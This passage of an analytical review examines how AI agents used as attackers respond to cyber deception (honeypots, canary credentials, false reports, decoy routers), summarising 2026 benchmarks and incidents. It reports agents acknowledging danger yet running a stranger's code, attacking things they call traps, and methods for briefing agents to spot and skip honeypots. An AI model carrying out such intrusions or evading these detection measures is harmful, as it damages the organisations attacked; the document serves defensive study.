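This only partly excuses the models, because they could have used a trap mark instead. If a model describes passwords.txt as an obvious honeypot and then puts an exploit mark on it, the mark contradicts the description. The model may have misinterpreted the form or given more weight to the instruction to find things to attack.

People weren't penalized for wrong marks either, yet they marked far fewer lines. Effort may be part of the reason. A person needed 45 to 60 minutes to complete all 174 items, most participants received no reward, and each extra mark meant reading and judging another line. Adding a line number to an answer takes a model almost no extra computation. Four participants also told the researchers they felt an urge to "get it right", even though nobody was scoring them. Others thought it was better to mark too much than too little, which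 is how the models seem to have behaved. The questionnaire therefore measures willingness to make an effort and worry about being wrong, as well as judgement.

Antani gave Kantrowitz another explanation, that models learned about hacking from public material such as competitions and practice machines. A file of passwords in a hacking puzzle is usually there for the player to find, so a model trained on thousands of puzzles might learn to go straight for such files. This is plausible, but the one relevant comparison in the study doesn't support it. Two small models with extra training on security, WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, took the bait 72% and 63% of the time, less often than average. They may just have marked fewer lines, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea.

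### What changes when an agent can turn back

An agent with tools finds out what happens after it takes the bait and can then revise its decision. Prinos and colleagues deliberately left this out of *Honeyquest for LLMs* so they could study the models' judgement separately from planning, memory and tool use. hrbrmstr reports that they call for further work to add these back.

*AgentLSD* (2026), which tested agents on security challenges containing traps, suggests what such work might find. An agent counted as taking the bait if it requested a fake page or used a planted credential at least once. The table shows how often agents took the bait in runs with traps, and how often they still solved the challenge.

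| Model | Took the bait | Solved the challenge after taking it | Solved the challenge without taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V4 took the bait most often, but this doesn't seem to have hurt it. After first requesting a decoy page, it produced extra reasoning and then moved on. GPT-OSS 120B took the bait less often but fared much worse when it did, spending a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about four for the other two models. The researchers conclude that withstanding deception depends less on avoiding a trap than on getting out of it.

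These comparisons are observational, because each agent's behaviour determined whether a run counted as baited. An agent already stuck on a challenge may be more likely to open a decoy page, which would make the decoy look more harmful than it is. The difference in time spent is harder to explain this way.

GPT-OSS 120B was also in Horizon3's study, where it took the bait in 79% of answers. This can't be compared directly with the 47%, since one rate is per questionnaire item and the other is per run. But GPT-OSS 120B scored close to the average of the 21 models on the questionnaire, and nothing in that result suggested it would have so much trouble leaving a trap. DeepSeek-V4 would have been the easiest of the three to catch for a defender who only wants an alert, but GPT-OSS 120B is a far better target for one who wants to waste an attacker's time.

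The recognition-action gap also appears when an agent puts the attacker's own machine at risk. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, a Japanese trade press article, describes tests that the security company NebuSec published in November 2026. Agents attacking its honeypots noted that running code from a stranger's server was dangerous, but ran it anyway because it seemed to serve their goal. The lack of a penalty in Horizon3's questionnaire therefore can't fully explain the gap.

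### One prompt for every model

A prompt can change how readily a model marks a line as useful, as well as what the model knows. A model told to be thorough may mark every line that might help, while one warned that an alarm will end the operation may mark fewer. Prinos and colleagues gave all 21 models the same prompt, so the models can be compared with one another, but the 78.5% rate applies only to those models under that prompt. An intruder would write his own prompt, which could produce a different rate.

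In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) raised the share of honeypots their attacking agent correctly identified from 19% to 97% by changing only its prompt.

The models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* had some warning, since the form invited them to mark traps, but they still took most of the bait. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues note that this conflicts with a Tracebit experiment in which telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Prinos's team doesn't know whether the difference comes from the prompts, the kind of bait or the test environment.

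## What agents do when told that deception may be present, 2026

In June 2026, a month before its test of refusal triggers, Tracebit published a benchmark that conflicts with *Honeyquest for LLMs*. It ran AI agents as attackers in an Amazon cloud account, and some of them got a warning that they might face deception. In a later benchmark, from October, agents found a false claim about deception in a planted document.

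Tracebit, which sells canaries, called offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a company like itself when it announced the June benchmark. It worried that a model could read enough data to notice decoys that don't fit their surroundings, such as a file nobody has opened for six months. Tracebit had a commercial interest in finding that canaries still work, so its summaries need careful reading.

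### Canaries against ten models

In the June benchmark, ten models carried out 951 attack runs. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the agents started with few permissions and reached administrator access in 14 minutes on average. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary raised an alert before the attack succeeded. The median time from the first decoy alert to the intruder's first damaging action was 8 minutes.

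The 95.9% leaves out those of the 951 runs in which the agent never compromised the account, and presumably the comparison runs in which the account had no canaries. It is also unclear exactly what the 14 minutes measures. Tracebit later described it as the average time the top models took to reach a critical action, which might be something short of administrator access. If the figure covers only the strongest models, a typical agent was slower.

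OffSeq's *Testing offensive AI agents in a cloud lab with deception tech* reproduces a Reddit post, apparently by the researchers, that begins "We repeated the Tularosa study". hrbrmstr also calls the benchmark a replication. It covers Tularosa's two main questions, how decoys affect attackers and how the mere idea of decoys affects them, but almost everything else is different. The agents attacked a cloud account instead of 50 Windows and Linux machines, and they had minutes of work to do instead of a day's. A different result would therefore not refute Tularosa's.

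Tracebit had one advantage in that it could run the same model with and without the warning, while Tularosa needed separate groups of people.

### What a warning from the operator changed

Tracebit reports that warned agents were "significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes". Brucato calls the drop in full compromise dramatic, and hrbrmstr mentions a particularly big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Tracebit's announcements of the benchmark don't give the warning's wording or the size of its effect. The wording could matter a great deal, since Tularosa's vague sentence seems to have prompted some testers to look for the deception.

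The warning didn't stop the agents from touching decoys. *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*, a newsletter from another security company, Datadog Security Labs, summarises the result as canaries still giving early warning when the models had been told deception might be present.

A small increase in caution could explain why warned agents did much less damage but still set off alarms. Suppose that taking over the account requires eight risky steps, and that an unwarned agent goes ahead with each of them 98% of the time. It completes all eight in 0.98⁸, or 85%, of runs. If the warning lowers that rate to 90%, the agent completes all eight in only 43% of runs. But touching a single canary is enough to set off an alert, and an agent cautious enough to pass up each of five canaries half the time would still touch at least one in 1 − 0.5⁵,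 or 97%, of runs.

The same arithmetic reduces the conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*. In this example, a questionnaire that records one decision at a time would show a drop of only eight percentage points, while full compromise would fall by half. *Honeyquest for LLMs* couldn't have measured even the small drop, because every model got the same form inviting it to mark traps, which left no unwarned answers for comparison.

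The stakes also differed, because a wrong mark on the questionnaire had no consequences for the models. In a follow-up test in July, Tracebit told its agents to act stealthily where possible and defined complete compromise as administrator access plus a lasting foothold. If the June agents had the same instructions, a warned agent had a good reason to skip the steps most likely to be detected, such as planting a backdoor, while still reading whatever secrets it could find. Opus 4.7 appears in both studies. It took the bait in 77% of its questionnaire answers, according to *Hacking the Hackers*, yet its success dropped sharply when Tracebit warned it. A model's rate of taking bait evidently depends on the consequences of a mistake and on what its operator has told it.

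These results do not show that the warned agents had become better at spotting decoys. An informal test shows how hard this is to judge. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025), a co-founder of Tracebit, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 for help attacking several cloud resources, once with a reminder that there might be a honeypot and once without. The reminder completely reversed the model's advice, but Cox did not say which resource, if any, was a honeypot, so the new advice could have been better or worse. The test was also a single example.

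### Warned people and warned agents

In the Tularosa study, testers who were warned about deception reached the decoys sooner than those who were not, but only half as many tried to log in to one. The warned agents similarly kept making contact with decoys but became less willing to go beyond that. Neither the warned testers nor the warned agents seem to have avoided detection.

The warning probably affects an agent more strongly than a person. In the Tularosa study, it was one sentence among the testers' other instructions, and at the end of the day, testers who had read it did not have a significantly higher belief that deception was present than those who hadn't. They may have forgotten the sentence or assumed the researchers were just being careful. An agent's instructions stay in its context, so the model processes the warning again at every step. The instructions also come from the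 party that AI companies train models to obey first. The warning may therefore affect an agent's decisions for the whole run.

A vague warning about deception in an agent's prompt looks like a bad choice for an intruder, because it would prevent much of the damage he wants and bring few of the benefits of stealth. He might well include one anyway, since Cox expected in 2025 that such reminders would appear in the prompts of quite unsophisticated attackers, who would presumably copy them from others without testing them.

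hrbrmstr suggests that disclosing the use of decoys could be a useful defence if the June result holds up. This would require the agent to react to a defender's notice as it does to its operator's warning, and the benchmark only tested the second. Tracebit itself concluded in July that the warning was no use to defenders, because they don't write the attacker's prompt.

### Knowing what to look for

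Intruders can do better than a vague warning by briefing their agents on how to recognise deception. In tests that Cordeiro and colleagues published in September 2026, such a briefing raised Rouxii's correct identification of honeypots from 19% to 97%, while false alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7%. Agents with and without the briefing came across nearly the same evidence, but the unbriefed agents didn't interpret the signs of a honeypot as deception.

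A numerical example shows why a briefing and a warning have such different effects. Suppose an agent at the haulage firm has found backup-02 and the real payroll database. It gives each a 10% chance of being a decoy, or odds of 1 to 9, and leaves alone anything more likely than not to be one. If a warning that deception may be present multiplies those odds by 12, they rise to 12 to 9, or 57%, and the agent leaves both machines alone. The warning has made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart. In signal detection theory, its threshold has gone up and its sensitivity hasn't changed.

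Now suppose the agent instead gets a briefing that describes a sign 20 times as common on decoys as on real machines. backup-02 has the sign, so its odds of being a decoy rise to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The payroll database doesn't have it, so its odds don't rise. The agent skips the decoy and attacks the database, as the intruder wanted.

The 97% is limited as a forecast because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, it concerns open-source honeypots and a prompt with specific clues for detecting them. Such clues may be of little use against decoys that defenders build or adapt themselves. The recognition-action gap also shows that an agent may identify a honeypot and still not avoid it. That gap may be a minor obstacle for an attacker who designs an agent with deception in mind, since Pasquini and colleagues also mention work by Xie and colleagues in which attacking agents can skip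 machines they suspect.

The nearest human equivalent is the red team in the Tularosa pilot, which read the decoy system's user guide before its last event. The three testers still struggled to identify decoys, although they worked out how to avoid setting off alerts. Rouxii's agents made far better use of what they were told. The comparison is loose, because the decoys were different and a user guide is not a guide to spotting decoys. Still, one would expect this difference, because a model can check every machine against a written list of signs without the boredom or forgetting that affects people.

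### A false report in the environment

A defender can't instruct an intruder's agent directly but can leave something for it to read. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tests nine ways of doing this on seven models. Tracebit calls all nine "context bombs", a name it had used in July only for text that triggers refusals. The new ones include encrypted files that an agent has to crack in several stages, a recovery service that answers very slowly, and a lure designed to get the agent to describe its access and intentions.

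Every agent got the same task, a low-privilege identity and two hours. The account contained real weaknesses, and an agent succeeded if it completed at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. Each of the seven models was tested under 11 conditions: each of the nine techniques alone, all nine together, and a baseline. The 773 completed runs average about ten for each of the 77 combinations of model and condition.

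The most striking result came from a fake penetration test report that labelled real targets as canaries. Four of the models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in 2 of 40 when the report was in the account and none of the other techniques were used. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

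In the example of the haulage firm, the agent now finds a document that reverses the contents of the briefing and lists the payroll database as a canary. If the agent considers such an entry 20 times as likely for a canary as for a real system, its estimate that the database is a canary rises to 69%, and it stays away from the one thing worth stealing. The agent reasons as it did before, which is sensible if the document is genuine, but this time the defender has chosen which machine the evidence points to.

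Like other false information, a label that calls a target a canary can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, so resistance to prompt injection wouldn't necessarily protect the agent. The label is also unusually hard to check, because the agent may have to touch the target, which will raise an alarm if the label is true.

Tracebit highlights the report's effect on the four models that never reached an objective when Tracebit combined all nine techniques. These were the easiest of the seven models to stop, so the 2 of 40 probably overstates how well the report would work on the other three. Still, sampling error could not explain a drop from 39 to 2. In these four models, the report alone did nearly as well as all nine techniques together, so the other eight could have added little.

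The result also bears on the idea that merely believing in deception makes attackers do worse. Tularosa found no significant effect of this kind in the testers who got a warning and no decoys. In Tracebit's account, the labelled targets were real, and the agents lost them because of something they had read. The claim that attackers can be held back by deception that isn't there therefore has better support for some AI agents than for people. However, the two tests weren't equivalent. The agents read a report that named particular targets, which is much more useful to a suspicious reader than a notice that there may be deception somewhere. Some of the Tularosa testers might also have believed such a report if they had been given one.

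### All nine techniques at once

With all nine techniques in the account, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, down from 70 of 71. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Baseline | All nine techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | all runs | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | all runs | 3 of 10 |
| GLM | all runs | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Astra succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, but with so few runs its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Astra still did worse, completing an average of 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. But the average across all models was only 0.23, or about 16 objectives in 70 runs, and Astra completed about 11 of them. Defenders can therefore expect much less protection against Astra than against the models on average.

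The baseline already contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison measures only what the new techniques add to them, not the effect of canaries alone. However, the agents reached an objective in all but one of the baseline runs, which suggests that unannounced canaries rarely stop an agent.

Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure. This makes the October figures better evidence of deception than the July ones, where refusal was the aim. The exclusions could also distort the October figures slightly if the traps made some models more likely to refuse or crash, because the remaining runs would then come from agents that reacted in other ways.

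A bigger problem is the two-hour limit. In the main results, an agent that would have broken into the account after three hours counts as a failure, just like one that gave up. The false report clearly made some agents give up, because they stopped with time left. But several of the other techniques work by wasting time, and a patient intruder could let the agent continue.

### Time and money

Staged encryption is the clearest example of delay without prevention. It raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but GLM still reached one in all ten runs. No agent had reached an objective five minutes into the runs with all nine techniques, compared with 41 of 71 in the baseline. Tracebit describes this early check as exploratory, and the result matters mainly to a defender who can respond within minutes of an alert.

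With all nine techniques in place, Astra worked for an average of 81 minutes, up from 9 in the baseline, and its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Astra spent some of that time on useful investigation and some after it had already reached an objective, so the increase in running time doesn't measure how long the defender was safe.

Tracebit's headline cost figure, the model bill per completed objective, rose from $1.33 to $31.10 across the six models with complete records. This 23-fold increase is mostly because the models completed far fewer objectives. The cost of a run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model. Sixteen objectives at $31.10 each come to about $500, spread over roughly 60 runs, so an average run with every trap in place cost about $8. The "denial of wallet" that Bridges and colleagues hope for would require much larger sums to discourage a criminal who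 expects to steal a payroll database. Tracebit accepts that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and considers it more valuable to keep them from their goal than to waste their time or money.

Suspicion might also slow agents down without any traps. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes OpenAI's advice at the Black Hat security conference that honeytokens slow an agent down by making it uncertain which credentials are safe to use. Cox argues that an agent aware of deception has to reason about it and proceed more carefully, so it would use more time and tokens even if it never touched a canary. This is plausible, but Tracebit's October figures don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the agents also spent time working on the traps. In at least some runs, the false report seems to have had the opposite effect, since an agent that believes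 the good targets are all canaries may stop at once and use very little time and few tokens.

### Where an agent's suspicion comes from

Most of the models tested in 2026 seem able to treat a system as a trap, but whether they do so, and which system they pick, depends heavily on the text in their context. Rouxii's unbriefed agents overlooked most honeypots, but agents given a different prompt recognised almost all of them from much the same evidence. Agents that read Tracebit's false report became so suspicious that they abandoned real targets. These experiments with warnings, briefings and false reports make it hard to conclude from the questionnaire results that agents lack suspicion.

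What people are told can affect their suspicion too. In the Tularosa pilot, testers labelled real machines as decoys because the researchers had told them to expect some. But people can also become suspicious without being told, from experience or from signs that an agent may never see as text.

An agent's suspicion may partly reflect a tendency to agree with what it reads. In their presentation of the June benchmark, Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, the researchers describe models that "tend to agree with whatever you put in front of them". They were talking about using AI in their own research, where a model may tell researchers what they want to hear. An attacking agent with the same tendency would accept a defender's false report as readily as its operator's warning. This tendency would also explain why a model can call something a trap on a questionnaire that mentions traps and then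 attack it because its instructions mention attacking.

Astra is the main reason to doubt that this will last. It still reached an objective in most runs against the full set of techniques, which included the same false report. Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its research to end up in training data soon. An intruder could also add one line to the prompt telling the agent to disregard any document that labels targets as canaries. The defender would then lose the benefit of the report but keep the canaries.

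A control experiment could show whether agents judge such documents or simply believe them. One group of agents would find a report that correctly lists the canaries, and another would find a report that wrongly lists real targets as canaries. The accounts would otherwise be identical, and both would contain other evidence of which targets are real. Agents are trusting the report if both groups avoid whatever it lists, but they have compared it with everything else they found if the first group avoids the canaries and the second attacks the real targets.

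## Where bait works and what it adds to ordinary defences, late 2026

The false report in Tracebit's October test kept some agents away from targets they could have broken into. Fixing those targets would also have protected them. Most experiments on agents can't show which works better, because they compare a network with decoys to one with no extra defence. A small set of studies from November 2026 compares decoys with hardening, which means removing a real weakness.

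### An agent that had no use for the decoys

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports four studies of agents attacking an invented web service that stores records. Anyone with the right key can export the records. The service's debug page, meant for programmers looking for faults, shows the real key to every visitor.

In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys around this leak, including a backup file containing a canary key and an old internal service whose address appeared in files that attackers often read. The attacker was a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on the researcher's own hardware. It opened the debug page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without requesting any of the decoys.

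The same thing happened when the fake internal service could produce endless pages for the agent to explore. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each version of the decoys, and the two sessions used exactly the same number of tokens. The second session may well have repeated the first, since the model had the same starting conditions and never touched the part of the decoys that differed.

One or two sessions can't show how often agents skip decoys, but they do show that an agent can skip them because it already has what it needs. An intruder who finds the payroll password on the haulage firm's first laptop has no reason to visit backup-02 either. A decoy that the attacker has to open therefore works only while the attacker is still searching. The Tularosa decoys detected every tester who faced them, but a scan alone could set them off.

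### Bait in place of the leak

For the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the spot where the leak had been. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions. In the third, a gateway in front of the service blocked a client for 15 minutes if it used the canary key.

| Condition | What the debug page does | Agent exported the records | Gateway cut the agent off |
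|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | Returns "not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and deception | Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session where the gateway didn't react, the agent read the canary key but sent a key the gateway didn't recognise, then ran out of turns without exporting anything.

Hardening alone prevented as many exports as hardening and deception together. Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses, while deception adds fast detection that identifies the attacking client. This seems right for the service in the experiment. If a defender only removed the debug page, the logs would show a request for a missing page, which could come from anyone, whereas the canary would show that somebody had tried to use a stolen key.

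But the comparison couldn't have favoured deception, however effective deception is. The service had one weakness, and the agent's instructions listed the addresses to look at. Fixing that weakness reduced exports to zero, so no further defence could improve the result. A fairer test would leave a second weakness that the defender doesn't know about, as most real networks have. Suppose the hardened service still loses its records to 40% of attackers through it, and half of those attackers try the canary key first. A gateway that permanently blocks anyone who tries the key would reduce the losses to 20%.

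The models were also much weaker than the ones a serious intruder could use, and the model in the second study could make only eight requests per session. Even for this model and this service, no successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

Recent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that hardening alone may not keep out the strongest models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, AISI built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and an official at Britain's NCSC warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security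 team. Still, defenders facing such a model can't assume that hardening has closed every route, so an alert is more useful than Ghifiardi's second study suggests.

### Sending attackers to a copy

A firm sometimes can't fix a weakness in time, or doesn't know it exists. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that diverts attackers from such weaknesses without fixing them.

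Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a web application's source code, plans fake pages and keys, and lists the places an attacker is most likely to probe. A simple program called a router then monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake key, opens a fake page or sends an attack to one of the listed places, the router treats the visitor as a confirmed attacker. It sends all the visitor's later requests to a separate copy of the application, which contains an invented secret.

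The researchers tried this against Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several agents to carry out an attack. ARTEX ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without the defence | Real application compromised with it | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
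| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set of tasks were valid, and each task had one run per condition. The effect is still far too large to be due to chance. Many of the attacks worked, as the last column shows, but on an application that held nothing of value.

This is clear evidence of diversion, with a control group and a count of what happened to the real target. It is consistent with Horizon3's questionnaire, which showed no diversion effect, because a model answering the questionnaire could mark both the bait and the real weakness. Here the router decides where the requests go, regardless of the agent's preferences.

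It is less clear how much the bait contributed. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs with this version of the defence, the router confirmed the attacker 28 times because of an attack on one of the listed places, and 23 times because of a fake page or another decoy. An ordinary filter that recognises attacks might have caught many of the 28. Roh and colleagues also didn't test a router that simply blocks confirmed attackers, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't show whether moving an attacker is better than blocking one. A blocked agent learns that it has been noticed and might come back from another address, while an agent on the copy may carry on and report success.

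The defence is weakest before the router confirms an attacker, because requests still reach the real application. The median delay was 27 seconds and six requests on the first set of tasks, and 20 seconds and five requests on the new tasks. But one ARTEX run sent more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. Those requests were harmless, but the same delay would have been damaging if ARTEX had been attacking a real weakness that Opus 4.8 had not listed. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set of tasks.

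The router also has to match requests to attackers. In the experiment, each attacker had its own entrance, which identified its requests. On the internet, an attacker who changes address would be treated as a new, unknown visitor. Planning costs only about $2 per application, but it requires the source code, which the haulage firm probably doesn't have for the payroll software it bought.

### How long agents stay in a honeypot

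Moving an attacker to a fake system gives the defender time if the attacker stays there. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents keep attacking honeypots in which a language model imitates one of 16 web applications, inventing the answer to every request. The researchers gave each agent a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and told it to stop if the goal proved impossible or the application looked like a honeypot.

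Agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to these model-run honeypots, compared with 30.7 to simpler, rule-based ones. They called the model-run honeypots fake in about 24% of runs, but identified most of the rule-based ones as fake. Believable answers therefore seem to keep agents busy for longer, as honeypot builders have long assumed they do with human intruders.

How long a honeypot delays an agent also depends on how quickly it answers. The typical answer took 3.3 seconds from the fastest honeypot model and 13.7 from the slowest. If agents waited for each answer before sending the next request, these two honeypots would have delayed them for about 4 and 16 minutes. The agents could shorten the delay by sending requests in batches, and some of them cited slow answers as a sign that the application was fake.

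The defender's instructions to the honeypot's model also matter. When Vero and colleagues told the model to convince the attacker that the application was secure, the average rose to 101.9 requests, but agents detected the honeypot in 45% of runs. Telling it to try prompt injection cut the average to 49.1 requests and raised detection to 50%. False statements worked better than orders, as in Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' experiments.

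The agents in *Honeyval* had only one application to attack. On a real network, an agent that got nowhere with one machine could try another, and a second copy of the agent might already be doing so. The 78.5 requests measure how long an agent will work on a fake when it has no alternative, and it would probably give up sooner in an attack with other targets available.

### From 108 minutes to 8

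Lead time is the time between the first decoy alert and the intruder's first damaging action. In the Tularosa Study, testers who got no warning triggered their first decoy alert after about 21 minutes and first aimed their main attack tool at a real machine after about 129, which gives a rough lead time of 108 minutes for people. The median for Tracebit's agents was 8 minutes.

These numbers measure different things. The 21 minutes is an average for testers whose network had decoys, but the 129 also includes testers who had none, so the 108-minute difference isn't the average gap for any group. A Tularosa decoy also raised an alert at the first packet, while a canary usually reacts later, when someone uses or opens it, which makes the agents' lead time shorter. On the other hand, pointing a tool at a machine does no damage by itself, so the testers' true lead time was probably longer than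 108 minutes. The settings also differed, since one was a company network and the other a cloud account. The factor of about 13 is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to doubt that the agents' lead time was shorter.

In 108 minutes, the haulage firm's engineer could read the alert on her phone, drive to the office and ask the owner whether she may disconnect the payroll server, but with only 8 minutes she would have to decide alone and immediately. Because 8 is a median, half of the runs with an alert before the damage would have given her even less time. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists approval chains that need human sign-off among the hardest gaps to close.

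Real intrusions can be this fast. Microsoft described an agent that went from searching public code for login secrets to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that a team could meet a five-minute target for answering alerts and still start investigating after the data was gone. The article also cautions that this single case doesn't show how fast such attacks usually are.

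An automatic response is much quicker. In Ghifiardi's third study, on Google's cloud, the attacker had a valid key but also logged in to a honeypot. The gateway refused the attacker's next export no more than 303 milliseconds after that login began, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was one observation, with the honeypot and the gateway on the same virtual machine. But even if a real company's systems took 100 times as long, they would still respond within about 30 seconds.

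A defender who expects intrusions by AI agents therefore has to decide in advance which responses an alert can trigger without human approval. Automatic responses are reasonable only if the alerts are nearly always right.

### When a firm's own agents take the bait

Decoys produce reliable alerts because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. In Ghifiardi's last study, however, a legitimate agent used a decoy key it found on the debug page, even though its instructions contained the correct one. The gateway cut it off along with the attackers. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it.

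Two encounters can't provide a rate, but it's possible to work out how much the rate matters. Let h be the share of agent sessions that are hostile, t the share of hostile sessions that touch the canary, and b the share of benign sessions that touch it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert is right is:

P(hostile | alert) = h × t / [h × t + (1 − h) × b]

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is hostile and 95% of hostile sessions touch the canary, as in Ghifiardi's second study. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are hostile and 95 of those trigger an alert. If 1% of benign sessions also touch the canary, they add 999 alerts, and only 95 of the 1,094 alerts come from hostile sessions. If 0.01% of benign sessions touch it, they add about 10 alerts, and 95 of the 105 come from hostile sessions. The table also shows what happens if hostile sessions are a hundred times rarer.

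| Benign sessions that touch the canary | Alerts that are right, 1 session in 1,000 hostile | Alerts that are right, 1 session in 100,000 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9% |

At the top left of the table, an automatic response would cut off more than ten harmless agents for every hostile one. The firm might accept this if each mistake blocked an agent for 15 minutes, but not if a mistake shut down the payroll server. For this reason, Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse.

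Nobody seems to have measured the benign rate well. Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler through the application after each defended run, and the router never misclassified it as an attacker in 117 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so it is too imprecise to separate the top row of the table from the bottom one. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a false alarm. The crawler also only followed links, whereas Ghifiardi's legitimate agent went wrong because it was looking for a key.

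The obvious remedy is to ignore alerts from trusted agents, which requires a way to recognise them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, the security company Cequence found that 63% of visits made under the name of Perplexity's agents were searches for secrets. Any bot can use such a name, so these visits may have had no connection to Perplexity. A firm would need its own agents to prove their identity, for example with a signature, as the agents in Ghifiardi's last study did.

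Some bait may be especially likely to attract benign agents. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), from Thinkst, a company that sells canaries, describes a decoy service that greets visiting agents, offers to help them and asks about their plans. Thinkst says attacking agents fell for it every time on its own test networks. It doesn't report a test with benign agents, which might accept an offer of help just as readily.

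The firm has one advantage here, because it writes its own agents' instructions. It can tell them which keys to use, and it can test them against its decoys before any automated response depends on the alerts.

### How common agent intruders are

The rate of 1 hostile session in 1,000 was an assumption, and the evidence for any particular rate is poor. In the first serious count, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research put vulnerable servers on the internet for about three months and planted text asking any language model to run an odd command. A scripted bot would ignore the request, and a person would need several seconds to read it and respond. Among 8,130,731 interactions, the researchers found eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. In one session they describe, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and they suspect that a human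 attacker had done what the text asked.

The count missed any agent that ignored the planted text, and it covered only one kind of server. But agents were clearly rare among the attackers who found these honeypots. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft still described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation that it had "not yet observed at scale".

That changed after an anonymous programmer released ARTEX in July 2026. Microsoft reported in October that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. According to *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026), the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. Most attempts failed, but some gave it privileged access in less than three hours. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

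Press reports sometimes merge two parts of this campaign. In one part, the group tried passwords on 327 accounts and failed more than 151,000 times. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft saw no successful login from this. In the other part, the group abused stolen application credentials from the IT company ConnectWise. More than 460 failed logins per account will set off ordinary alarms, so a fake account would add little. Someone using a stolen credential can look like a legitimate application, so a canary among the credentials would be far more useful.

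By late November, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX, all linked to China or North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-driven attacks rise markedly since September. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in government and critical infrastructure.

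It is still unknown what share of the agents visiting a particular website or network is hostile, and the share probably varies so much that each firm would have to measure its own. The company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running ARTEX or similar programs on 8,105 hosts, but as Eurasia Review notes, such a count is little evidence of how many of them attacked anyone. The same article mentions 40 hacking incidents at South Korean financial firms in about five weeks, but that total includes all reported incidents, not only attacks by agents. Even so, agent intruders are now common enough that a firm should plan for them.

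### Operators who supervise agents

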